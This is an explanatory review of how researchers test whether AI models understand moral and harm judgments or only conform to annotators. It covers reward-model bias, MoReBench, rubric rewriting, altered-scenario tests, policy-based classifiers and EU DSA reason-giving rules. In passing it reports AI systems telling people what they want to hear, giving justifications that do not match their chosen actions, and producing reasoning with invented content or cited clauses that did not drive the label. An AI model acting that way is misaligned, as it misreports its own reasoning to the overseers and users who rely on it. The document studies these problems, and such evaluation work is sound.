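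The likely cause is that general reward models learn to reward safe, pleasant language. ArmoRM's scores rose with how inoffensive an explanation sounded (correlation 0.45) and fell with how negative it sounded (−0.40). Sanitized explanations received rewards 37% higher on average. An explanation that said only that the joke "may offend some people" would therefore score well. This probably affects explanations of the bank message less, since one can describe fraud without offensive words.

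How bad this is depends on whether the third explanation is better, and people's preference for it was weaker than the experiment's design assumes. Vecchi and colleagues had crowdworkers rank the explanations of 200 posts and discarded 257 of the 600 rankings as careless. On offensive posts, the remaining workers preferred the third explanation to the second 59% of the time. They ranked all three in the expected order on 21% of those posts, compared with about 17% by chance. The reward models' scores still run opposite to people's preference, but that preference is modest. Language models wrote all the explanations, so the results may not hold for reasons that moderators write.

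Vecchi and colleagues then built a reward model, HARM, by reweighting ArmoRM's separate scores for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. They trained it on pairs of explanations ordered by their rule that more information makes a better explanation of an offensive post. HARM scored the third explanation above the second in 79% of comparisons. A scorer that agreed perfectly with the crowdworkers would have chosen the third explanation only about 59% of the time on offensive posts, so HARM's higher figure reflects how well it learned the researchers' rule.

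## Do rationale benchmarks measure understanding or conformity?

To tell whether a high score reflects understanding or conformity, researchers need to know what understanding lets a model do that conformity alone doesn't.

### Six abilities

*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) describes moral understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a moral claim is true accepts the claim, accepts the right reason for it, and can do six things with them. In the bank message example, the claim is that the message is harmful, and the reason is that it tricks a customer out of her money. A similar case might be a phone call in which someone poses as the tax office to get a person's card details.

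| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | See the point when a colleague says the text tricks the customer |
| Explain the claim in one's own words | Say what is wrong with the text without repeating the colleague |
| Get from the reason to the claim | Hear only that a text tricks a customer out of her money, and conclude that it is harmful |
| Do the same in a similar case | Hear that a caller poses as the tax office to get card details, and conclude that the call is harmful |
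| Get from the claim to the reason | Hear that the text is harmful, and say that it tricks her out of her money |
| Do the same in a similar case | Hear that the call is harmful, and say what is wrong with it |

Rationale benchmarks mostly test the fifth ability. A person could have that ability from memory but lack the fourth and sixth, which involve unfamiliar cases. Hills repeats the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism. He recognizes flagrant cases and can sometimes follow an explanation of a subtler one, but he is bad at recognizing new subtle cases himself. Peter would do well on a benchmark made of flagrant cases.

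Conformity, by contrast, means reproducing what the annotators happened to say. Suppose a different pool had labelled the bank message and 60% had written "exploitation". A conforming model trained on their answers would say "exploitation" too, although the message was the same. A model that understands should change its reason when the request changes. Most benchmarks hold both the requests and the annotators fixed, so their scores can't show whether a model's reasons depend on the request or on who labelled it. They may well depend on both, since annotators who write "fraud" are right.

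*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* calls Hills's account too narrow, partly because it leaves out what people learn from their own experience. The paper proposes that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. This dispute matters less for testing models than for philosophy, because a model that could explain the bank message and then approve the tax call would fail on either account.

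### Good answers and competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, drew a related distinction between moral performance and moral competence in *Nature* in 2026. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked on the paper, explained to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, that performance is producing appropriate answers and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," he said.

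The first obstacle to testing for competence is what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. That data includes the standard moral test questions and decades of commentary on them, so Haas and colleagues want new questions designed to detect when a model is predicting what people want to hear.

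A second obstacle is that moral verdicts depend on many considerations at once. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A good test would change both kinds of detail and check that the model responds only to the relevant ones. Haas and colleagues also point out that moral norms vary between cultures, and they don't think a clever test can solve that.

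Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also complain in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus on whether models match human judgments. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) add that the usual scenarios already identify the moral features for the model, and that researchers tend to test whether models predict the right verdict instead of how they reason. They propose scoring five skills separately: identifying the relevant features, weighting them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgment, and noticing when information is missing.

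One might reply that a model that answered every new case correctly would lack nothing worth having. Hills's abilities can be observed in what a person does, so on that account the difference between performance and competence depends largely on how varied the test is. For Haas and colleagues, competence also depends on what produced the answer, which is the problem of faithfulness again. They also care about competence for a practical reason, because they think it is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when developers use it at scale, in situations nobody tested.

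### MoReBench

The largest attempt to score moral reasoning against human reasons is *MoReBench* (2025), which has 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for judging an answer. In some dilemmas, a person seeks advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In others, an AI system must decide by itself what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

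The project recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates. For each dilemma, one expert wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria and a second expert reviewed it. Every criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A judge model then decides, criterion by criterion, whether an answer meets it. An answer earns a criterion's weight by meeting a positive one or avoiding a negative one:

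score = weight of the criteria it gets right / total weight, ignoring minus signs

Here is an invented rubric for a bank that is wondering whether to send its customers fake fraud texts as training.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer do this? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that the texts deceive customers | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Weighs the deception against the losses it could prevent | +2 | Yes | 2 |
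| Suggests asking customers to opt in | +1 | No | 0 |
| Advises the bank to keep real passcodes | −3 | No | 3 |

The answer scores 8/9, or 89%. A blank page would score 3/9, because it doesn't advise anything harmful. Negative criteria are much rarer in the real rubrics, where they carry about 10% of the total weight, so a blank page would score roughly 10 points out of 100.

This format avoids some of the problems with a single gold reason. A rubric can list all three reasons for calling the bank message harmful, and a model that names all three gets credit for each. However, the list still includes only the reasons that one or two experts thought of.

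*MoReBench* reports its main results for models' "thinking traces", the reasoning they write before they answer. On average, 14 models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against one another. (The paper's text gives 77.5% and 41.5%, but its scores for individual models average to the higher figures.) They satisfied 50–54% of the criteria in each of the other three groups, which cover identifying considerations, reasoning clearly and giving helpful advice. The score for avoiding harmful advice may be high partly because it is easy to leave something unsaid.

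Scores had almost no relationship to models' results in mathematics, coding or general reasoning, and in several families a smaller model beat the largest one. Smaller models tend to write out more of their reasoning, which gives the judge more to credit. A second version of the benchmark corrects for this by dividing scores by length, and on that version the largest models did best in most families.

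A model's score also depends heavily on whether the judge reads its thinking or its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking traces included 32.1% of the experts' considerations, the lowest share of any model. But in a later analysis by Zhu and Lazar (2026), *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, its final answers to the same public dilemmas scored 75.1, the highest of 13 models. The developers of closed models such as Gemini usually show only summaries of the thinking, so the low figure may reflect the summary more than the model.

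In one of two tests of whether the rubrics reward conformity, experts wrote their own answers of about 500 words to 30 dilemmas, and some argued for opposite conclusions. Good answers on the two sides scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the rubrics don't seem to favour one verdict.

But 0.53 is a low score for a good answer by an expert. If it is on the same scale as the models' scores, people with training in moral philosophy earned only about half the marks on a colleague's rubric, while the final answers in Zhu and Lazar's analysis averaged 70.9. This suggests that a good moral analysis can leave out much of what another expert wanted to see. It doesn't show that the models reason better than philosophers, because the experts kept to about 500 words and a longer answer can meet more criteria.

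In the other test, which concerned the judge, two experts independently decided whether models' answers met particular criteria and agreed closely (kappa 0.75). People can therefore agree on whether an answer contains a reason even if they would have chosen different reasons themselves.

*MoReBench* also has 150 scenarios in which the model must reason under a named moral theory. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian deontology and 64.8% on utilitarianism, but 58.0% on virtue ethics. Naming the theory removes one source of conformity, since a model no longer has to infer which principles the expert holds.

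### Asking models to write the rubric

Zhu and Lazar think *MoReBench* makes models look worse at moral reasoning than they are. They argue that an open answer has to make a case, so it leaves out considerations the model could have listed. So they gave models the same task as the philosophers, which was to write a rubric for each dilemma. They then used the *MoReBench* judge to check whether each human criterion made the same point as something in the model's rubric.

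| Model | Score of its open answers | Human criteria captured by its rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

(Both columns weight the criteria by importance and cover the same 100 dilemmas.)

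They next counted the considerations that appeared in only one side's rubrics. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, 5,748 appeared only in the models' rubrics, 2.26 times the 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write an admiring anniversary piece about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosopher's rubric included the points that another journalist might write the piece anyway and that the rest of the band may be blameless. Only GPT-5.4's rubric included the point that the journalist's lifelong devotion to the band could bias the decision.

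Finally, Zhu and Lazar blame the wording of the human criteria. The instructions for *MoReBench* say that criteria should reflect what most good answers would include, not one particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against that rule and rewrote those that broke it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the rewrites. Together they changed 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

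For a dilemma about refusing medication, one of the original criteria required an answer to explain that refusal "leaves your therapist with an unclear path forward". A sensible adviser could easily leave that out. The rewritten criterion requires an answer to explain the practical implications of refusing, including how it may affect treatment options and future care.

Small differences in wording can also change the judge's verdict. In a dilemma about a student who wants to keep a German shepherd at college, the human criterion was whether the answer "honestly assesses" if a small dormitory room is "suitable and humane" for the dog. GPT-5.4's criterion was whether the answer considers the dog's welfare and whether campus life suits the dog. The judge failed GPT-5.4's answer on the first criterion and passed it on the second.

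### How far the challenge goes

Zhu and Lazar make a strong case that a model can score low on *MoReBench* because it didn't say what one philosopher had in mind. Their evidence that models reason well is weaker, because their own measures barely distinguish between models.

LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, captured 86.2% of the human criteria, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and less than three points behind Claude Opus 4.6. But its open answers scored about 17 points lower than Claude's. Perhaps, as Zhu and Lazar suggest, small models have learned nearly all the moral considerations that large ones have and are only worse at using them. Or almost any long list of sensible moral points may capture more than 80% of a human rubric.

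The second possibility is worth taking seriously. The judge could count a match even if the model's criterion stated the point as a failure or a negation, and models lost nothing for adding criteria that the philosopher hadn't written, so the scoring rewards reciting a whole usage policy. The models also wrote more criteria than the philosophers, which gave them more chances to match. In a separate sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma and Claude Opus 4.6 about 28, against about 23 for the philosophers. A comparison based on similarity of wording and content found a close match for only 53.5% of the philosophers' points, though it will have missed some matches that differed only in phrasing.

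A useful control would compare each human rubric with a model's rubric for a different dilemma. If the model's rubric for the German shepherd dilemma captured 60% of the human criteria for the music journalist dilemma, much of the 86.2% would come from generic points such as considering everyone affected. A result of 10% would give Zhu and Lazar's reading much stronger support.

The models' lead in new considerations is also smaller than it first appears. Of their 5,748 unique points, 2,559 concern practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, and 829 concern uncertainty. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not count as substantive moral considerations. Without those two categories, the ratio falls from 2.26 to about 1.4. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers raised slightly more unique points than the models (917 against 878). Still,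 Zhu and Lazar chose dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points, so even 1.4 is a respectable result for the models.

The rewriting probably went too far. The three stronger models that Zhu and Lazar rechecked satisfied 58.5% of the faulty criteria before the rewrite and 96.3% afterwards, but only about 87% of the criteria that had followed the rule from the start. If the rewrite had only made the faulty criteria follow the rule, one might expect them to end up about as hard as the others. By that rough comparison, about a quarter of the gain came from making the criteria easier than the rule required. Even Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, now scores 89.0, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

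The 44% figure also depends on which judge applies the rule. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three language models that Zhu and Lazar tried as judges. All three agreed that 23.8% of a sample of human-written criteria broke the rule, compared with 5.8% of model-written criteria. So the philosophers broke the rule more often than the models did, at least when language models were the judges.

The rule that criteria should reflect what most good answers would include makes understanding hard to measure, because it rewards a model for giving the usual reasons. In the bank message example, only 20% of annotators named the exploitation of an old person, so someone applying the rule strictly might cut that criterion as one particular line of argument, even though it is true. Specific criteria test whether a model's reasoning matches that of the expert who wrote them, but general criteria are so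 easy to meet that a very small model gets nearly full marks.

Zhu and Lazar write that a model can do well at writing rubrics and still fail in messier settings, and that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right reasons. In Hills's terms, the results show that models can supply explanations for a given dilemma, but they don't show what happens when the dilemma changes.

### Changing the bank message

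Researchers could test understanding more directly by altering a request, such as the bank message, and checking whether the verdict and the reason change as they should. This test draws on Hills's fourth and sixth abilities.

Two pools of annotators could give the same mix of reasons for calling a request harmful, with 50% naming fraud, 30% credential theft and 20% exploitation, but differ in which reasons they accept. In the first pool, each annotator accepts only the reason she named. In the second, every annotator accepts all three and chose one to write down. In both pools, any reason an annotator accepts is enough for her to call a request harmful.

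| Version of the request | Grounds that remain | First pool: share who say harmful | Second pool: share who say harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bank message | All three | 100% | 100% |
| The customer is 30 | Fraud, credentials | 80% | 100% |
| Customers have agreed to fake fraud texts as training, but the exercise keeps the real passcodes they send | Credentials | 30% | 100% |
| The same exercise, but it keeps nothing | None | 0% | 0% |
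| An honest but relentless sales message to a confused 85-year-old | Exploitation | 20% | 100% |

When the customer is 30 instead of elderly, an annotator in the first pool who cited age changes her verdict, while one in the second pool who cited age keeps her verdict but has to change her reason. A model's reason is more revealing than its verdict. If the model still objects to the exploitation of an elderly customer, it is repeating something it learned about similar messages.

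A model that always says "fraud" passes that version but fails on the agreed training exercise, where nobody is trying to take the customers' money and the objection is that the bank keeps their passcodes. The exercise also divides the annotators in the first pool. The 30% who cited credentials still object and the other 70% don't, so two annotators picked at random agree on the verdict only 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²), whereas they always agreed on the original.

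The original message hides the difference because it contains something for everyone to object to. In symbols, let Aᵢ be the set of grounds that annotator i accepts and G(x) the set of grounds present in request x. Then:

annotator i calls x harmful if Aᵢ ∩ G(x) is not empty

When G(x) contains all three grounds, every annotator who accepts at least one of them labels the request harmful, so their agreement is very weak evidence about which grounds each accepts. An annotator who objects only to fraud and one who objects only to credential theft would agree on such a request. But across the eight possible combinations of the three grounds, they agree in only four, when fraud and theft are both present or both absent. If each ground appeared independently in half of all requests, their kappa would be zero.

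In practice, the grounds for calling a request harmful often occur together. Scammers who pose as banks usually want passcodes and often target old people, so these two annotators would agree almost perfectly on a dataset of flagrant scams. This overlap also lets a model learn one ground as a stand-in for another. The disagreement appears only when a request meets one annotator's ground but not the other's, and by then a developer may have trained a guardrail on the assumption that everyone agreed.

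A real pool will lie between the two in the table. Annotators may also accept a reason without thinking it enough to make a request harmful. For example, they might say that pressing an old person to buy insurance is distasteful but not harmful.

### Tests that change the grounds

Researchers have begun to run tests of this kind, mostly on moral dilemmas and short descriptions of behaviour. In earlier work, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, which is about as close to perfect conformity as anyone could ask. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of those scenarios and changed a word or two so that the moral facts changed while the sentence stayed almost the same. These are some of the average ratings before and after the change, with negative numbers for immoral behaviour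 and positive ones for moral behaviour:

| Scenario and change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closed the elevator door on an elderly neighbor → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Pays off debts before buying things for themselves → food for their children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
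| Broke a wounded combatant's hand to gain information → took his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |
| Copied a classmate's exam answers → notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

In the first three, people's ratings changed but the model's hardly did. For example, it still rated shutting the door on the mosquito as wrong. Its ratings had matched people's on the originals without tracking what people were responding to. In the last two, the model's ratings changed slightly more than people's did, so it wasn't simply insensitive to wording. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and current models might do much better. Some of the altered sentences are also so odd that people may have disagreed about what they meant.

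A test like this also needs controls in which the verdict should stay the same, like May's Monday and Tuesday. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to make them by having a language model change one morally irrelevant detail of a dilemma, such as the weather or the time of day. Irrelevant details do seem to affect models' judgments. Zhu and Lazar cite three papers, including the one by Kilov and colleagues, which argue that they can do so in ways nobody could defend. Another of the three, from 2026, found that incidental emotional context could shift moral judgments by more than 30%. If a model changes its verdict on the bank message when the customer is 30, researchers should first check that it doesn't also change when the customer is called Margaret.

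Another approach is to question a model about its reasons. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, asked four models whether a text was toxic and why. If a model answered yes, they showed it each of its reasons separately and asked whether that reason was enough. They assumed each one should be, since a single violation makes a text toxic. If a model answered no, they assumed every reason should be necessary, because a text is safe only if nothing is wrong with it.

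The models gave plausible explanations but did badly on these follow-up questions. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, upheld its full list of reasons more than 90% of the time. But when given its reasons for a "toxic" verdict one at a time, it scored between 0.06 and 0.14 out of 1 across five datasets, mostly because it rated the single reason insufficient. The best model on this measure, Llama 3.1 8B, scored between 0.34 and 0.38. It often rated one reason as sufficient but then added more.

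The larger model's answers could be consistent, although Mothilal and colleagues count them as inconsistent. Someone can think that a rude word, a stereotype and a sneering tone together make a post toxic, but that none of them would do so alone. In the bank message, the assumption that each reason is enough on its own works well for fraud but less well for the customer's age, which mostly makes the fraud worse. The study had no human answers for comparison, and annotators might well reply as the larger model did. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) takes a similar approach with fewer assumptions about how reasons combine. It challenges each step of a model's argument, on the theory that an imitation of reasoning will fail when someone questions the steps.

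Researchers can also compare what models write with what they choose. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models, regardless of size, nearly always justified themselves in the language of the two highest stages on a scale of moral development. Some models' justifications did not match the actions they chose. The paper proposes pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded answer conflicts with the correct one. Harvard's Ash Center describes a study in which models called tragic trade-offs difficult but resolved them almost identically every time, whereas people who are truly undecided choose more or less at random. Scoring only the explanations would have suggested that the models found these choices difficult in the way people do.

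Researchers may eventually be able to see which ground a model responds to by looking inside it. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses 73 pairs of sentences such as "Lying to save innocent lives is morally" and "Lying to save your public face is morally" to find the components in 14 models that react to the moral difference. Those components might only be reacting to words like "innocent", so the researchers also compared pairs about etiquette, aesthetics and other non-moral standards. They warn that their first estimates are inflated because they used the same pairs to choose the components and make the estimates, and they then tested the components on new pairs.

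All of these tests need a way to decide which answer is right. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects that existing tests of competence, including the one by Kilov and colleagues, still use human judgments as the standard, which is awkward when people's values differ. For the agreed training exercise, a majority vote in the first pool would produce the label "safe", and a model that objected to keeping the passcodes would lose marks for disagreeing with 70% of annotators.

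Researchers could instead check whether a model's verdicts fit its own stated reasons, which requires no human answer key. But a model can be consistent and wrong. Suppose it objects to the bank message only because the message uses the bank's name without permission. It would give that reason for every version and approve the same scam from an invented bank without contradicting itself. This model would not meet Hills's definition, which requires the right reason, but applying that definition still requires somebody to decide which reasons are right.

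## What could replace a single gold reason, and when is one right?

A single gold reason is defensible when somebody has already decided which reason is right. For example, a written policy may put a kind of request under one clause, or the reason may determine which team handles a case or what a user can appeal against. The gold reason must come from the policy or the platform's records, not from a vote among annotators.

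### When a policy supplies the reason

Developers train traditional moderation classifiers on thousands of labelled examples, and the classifiers infer the rules from the labels without being given the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that take a policy along with the text to classify and reason about how the policy applies before returning a label. To change the rules, a developer only has to rewrite the policy.

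If an online forum has a rule against fraud but none about privacy or the treatment of older people, its moderators could remove the bank message only as fraud. "It exploits an old person" would still be true, but it wouldn't identify the rule the message broke. Under Anthropic's policy there is no single answer, because the message breaks four clauses. To get one gold reason from such a policy, a developer would have to add a priority rule, such as filing each case under the most serious clause it breaks.

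OpenAI's own test uses a gold label for each of several policies instead of a single gold reason. It gives a model all the policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the model's label matches the gold label under every one. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores of 46.3% for the larger model, 43.6% for the smaller, and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the company's internal version. These scores understate how often the models get an individual policy right, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If there were five policies and the larger model's mistakes on them were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean that it got each policy right about 86% of the time.

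Those scores measure only the labels, not the reasoning behind them. OpenAI warns that the written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the developer supplied. A model could correctly flag the bank message for the forum but cite a privacy rule the forum doesn't have. That mistake is easy to find by checking the policy for the rule.

It is probably safer to test a model against a gold clause than to train it to cite one. A model rewarded for writing the expected clause in its reasoning might learn to write it even when something else produced the label. OpenAI chose not to train the reasoning directly, and considers it critical to understand how these models reach their classifications.

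Giving a model a policy doesn't stop it from conforming to human judgment either. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments, and where a policy was vague, those experts decided what it meant.

### When the reason decides what happens next

OpenAI also uses Safety Reasoner to sort other models' outputs by a detailed taxonomy "to determine how best to respond". The label "harmful" isn't enough to choose a reply. For example, two annotators might agree that a chatbot shouldn't say how much of a painkiller is fatal. If the worry is that the user is suicidal, the chatbot should offer support and a crisis line number, but a crisis line would be irrelevant if the worry is that he means to poison his wife.

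Under European law, the reason a post is harmful can also affect what a company must do about it. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies that store content for their users to promptly inform the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Two moderators might delete the same post, one as harassment and the other as a death threat, but only the second would have a reason to notify the authorities.

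A vote on the main reason could be dangerous here. If four annotators write "harassment" and one writes "death threat", the gold reason leaves out the one ground that creates a legal duty. A benchmark for this purpose should include a yes-or-no question about each ground that has its own consequences, and it should penalize a missed threat to life more than a missed insult.

### The duty to give reasons

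Article 17 of the DSA, which EUR-Lex (2026) lists as in force, requires these companies to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove or restrict content. According to the Council of the EU's text, the statement must include the facts the company relied on, the law or term of service it applied, and an explanation of why the content falls under it. Companies do not have to provide a statement if, for example, they have no contact details for the user or the content is deceptive mass advertising.

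The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement as a tool for understanding and potentially challenging moderation decisions. Suppose a bank posts its sample fraud texts as a warning, and a platform deletes the post. If the stated reason is fraud, the bank can reply that it collects nothing, and if the reason is impersonation, it can prove its identity. The stated grounds also help define the dispute. Users can take a case to an independent settlement body, but a platform may refuse to take part if the parties have already resolved a dispute about the same content on the same grounds.

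Article 17 therefore requires the reason the platform relied on, even if a better one was available. Annotators can't supply that reason afterwards, however many of them agree, because they weren't there when the moderator decided. A platform has to record it at the time. Meta couldn't explain its repeated mistake over the Arabic slurs because its reviewers had recorded no reasons.

The law lets a platform give more than one ground. Platforms must send their statements to a public database, and the European Commission's *API and Schema* specifies their format. Each statement must have one main category out of 16 and can include others. A platform that removed the bank message could file it under "Scams and/or fraud" and add "Data protection and privacy violations". None of the 16 covers the exploitation of older people, so that ground would have to go in the free-text explanation.

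A platform can formally give a reason and still tell the user very little. The German civil rights group GFF, in a complaint about YouTube, argues that a general reference to the terms of service is not a sufficient reason. ITIF, an American think tank, criticizes catch-all reasons such as "scope of platform service" in *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025). The current form no longer has that category, but it still has a single category for "illegal or harmful speech", which ITIF wants the Commission to split.

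### Three answers to score

Most benchmarks have no policy or moderation record that settles which reason should be the gold one. Suppose three models all label the bank message harmful. The first lists only fraud as its reason, the second lists only exploitation of an old person, and the third lists fraud, credential theft, exploitation of an old person and a threat of violence. The third model's first three reasons are correct, but the message contains no threat.

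| Method | Fraud only | Exploitation only | All three grounds and a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gold reason: does the answer include "fraud"? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accepted set: share of the answer's grounds that are in the set | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Distribution: overlap with the annotators' 50/30/20 split | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Validity ratings: share of perfectly attentive raters who find no error | 1 | 1 | 0 |
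| Open rubric: points out of 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Separate marks: true | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Separate marks: relevant to harm | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Separate marks: enough for the verdict | Yes | Disputed | Yes |

The answer with the invented threat scores highest under the distribution and the rubric, and ties for first under the single gold reason. All of these methods grade only what a model writes. Finding out whether its verdict depends on the reason it gives still requires tests that change the grounds for calling the request harmful.

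### A set of accepted reasons

The simplest replacement for a single gold reason is a list of every valid reason, with credit for naming any of them. The benchmark then no longer marks the model wrong for citing the customer's age.

The list of reasons has to be complete, which takes more annotators than most projects use. If each annotator gives one reason and 20% name exploitation, a panel of five will miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A project would need 14 annotators for a 95% chance that at least one names it. Asking each annotator for every reason they can think of would reduce that number considerably.

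Experts can write the list instead, but they may leave out reasons that other people find important. Oesterling and colleagues found an example in DICES, the collection of human safety ratings. When a user said something objectionable, the chatbot sometimes changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts labelled these replies safe, but some annotators called them unsafe, apparently because the chatbot seemed to accept what the user had said. Oesterling and colleagues think those annotators' view has merit and that the policy was unclear.

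They also suggest widening a majority's rules by adding those that only an underrepresented group's labels support. The same could work for a list of reasons. But some DICES annotators misread the task and judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's reply, so adding every minority rule would add their mistakes too. Somebody has to check each new reason before it goes on the list.

Even a complete list treats all its entries as equal, so a model could answer "fraud" for every scam and get full marks, whatever else was wrong with the request. How much to penalize false grounds is also a choice. A score of 0.75 may be fair for an essay about the bank message, but a platform that believed the invented threat might report the sender to the police for a crime nobody had committed.

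### A distribution over reasons

Instead of choosing among annotators' reasons, a benchmark can keep the proportions and ask how closely a model reproduces them. One simple measure spreads an answer's weight equally over the grounds it names and adds up the overlap:

overlap = sum over all grounds of the smaller of (annotators' share, answer's share)

The answer with four grounds puts 0.25 on each. It overlaps by 0.25 on fraud, 0.25 on credentials, 0.20 on exploitation and nothing on violence, for a total of 0.70. "Fraud" alone gets 0.50. Spreading the weight pays so well that it more than makes up for the false ground. Asking models to state their own percentages would be fairer, but a model would then get full marks by answering 50/30/20, which is a prediction about annotators. (Averaged highlights apply the same idea to single words, and had mixed results on HateXplain.)

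A platform needs to know what proportion of annotators gave each reason if it wants to predict what users will complain about. A developer testing whether a model understands harm doesn't need those proportions, because a sound reason that nobody mentioned and a false one both have a share of zero.

Estimating the proportions also takes many annotators. DICES has 123 ratings for each of 350 conversations. If the true share were 50%, an estimate from a random sample of 123 annotators would usually be within nine percentage points of it. With five annotators, the margin is about 44 points.

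The answer also depends on which annotators are in the pool. In one DICES conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Oesterling and colleagues found that Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. A younger pool would therefore produce a different distribution for the same conversation. The researchers don't claim that age causes such judgments.

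### Asking people whether a reason is valid

Raters can also judge each answer directly, as VariErr's annotators did with explanations of sentence pairs. This works without a list of reasons, and a rare but valid reason can get full marks. However, the raters must be able to judge a reason separately from the verdict it supports.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well people do this. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture of a social situation, a short description of it, and a model's step-by-step reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had deleted an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Half of the verdicts matched the labels in an existing benchmark. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated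 how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

Trust closely followed agreement with the verdict (correlation 0.82). Someone who thinks a verdict is right has some reason to trust the system that gave it, so this isn't very surprising. The error reports matter more for validity ratings:

| Error in the reasoning | Reported an error, all participants | Verdict matched the benchmark | Verdict contradicted it |
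|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

People reported more errors when the verdict contradicted the benchmark, but they reported more in sound reasoning too. Subtracting these false alarms, they caught invented details 47 points more often than chance suspicion would explain when the verdict matched, and 51 points more often when it didn't. For missing steps, the figures are 27 and 21. A verdict they disliked seems to have made people more suspicious without making them much better at telling good reasoning from bad. (Their suspicion wasn't foolish. If a conclusion is wrong, there is probably something wrong with the argument for it.)

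People also reported errors more often when the reasoning used words like "might" (50.4% of the time) than when it used words like "clearly" (40.5%), although their agreement and trust hardly changed.

This means a "yes" or "no" on validity is stronger evidence from some raters than from others. When the verdict matched the benchmark, people objected to invented details about 13 times as often as they objected to sound reasoning (51% against 4%). When it didn't match, they objected only about three times as often (78% against 27%). Each group had only about 100 people, so the 13 is a rough estimate. Still, an objection deserves more weight when the rater accepts the verdict, and an approval deserves more when the rater rejects it. Projects should therefore record each rater's own verdict before showing them any reasons.

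Adding raters doesn't necessarily help. Everyone agrees that the bank message is harmful, so suppose each rater catches the invented threat 51% of the time, as in the column where the verdict matched. A majority of five independent raters would then approve the answer 48% of the time. If a single objection were enough to send an answer to review, the five raters would catch the invented threat 97% of the time, but they would also send 18% of sound answers to review. That share would rise to 79% on a request where the raters reject the verdict. Raters would probably find "it threatens violence" easier to catch than an invented detail in a long argument about a picture, so these figures illustrate a risk rather than predict actual error rates.

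Missing grounds are a bigger problem. The answer "fraud" leaves out two of the bank message's three grounds, and most raters would probably approve it without noticing. Park and colleagues accept that participants may have found some of the deleted steps too obvious to mention. Still, validity ratings can show that a reason is sound but reveal little about what it omits. A project that needs complete reasons should give raters a list of grounds and ask which ones the answer left out.

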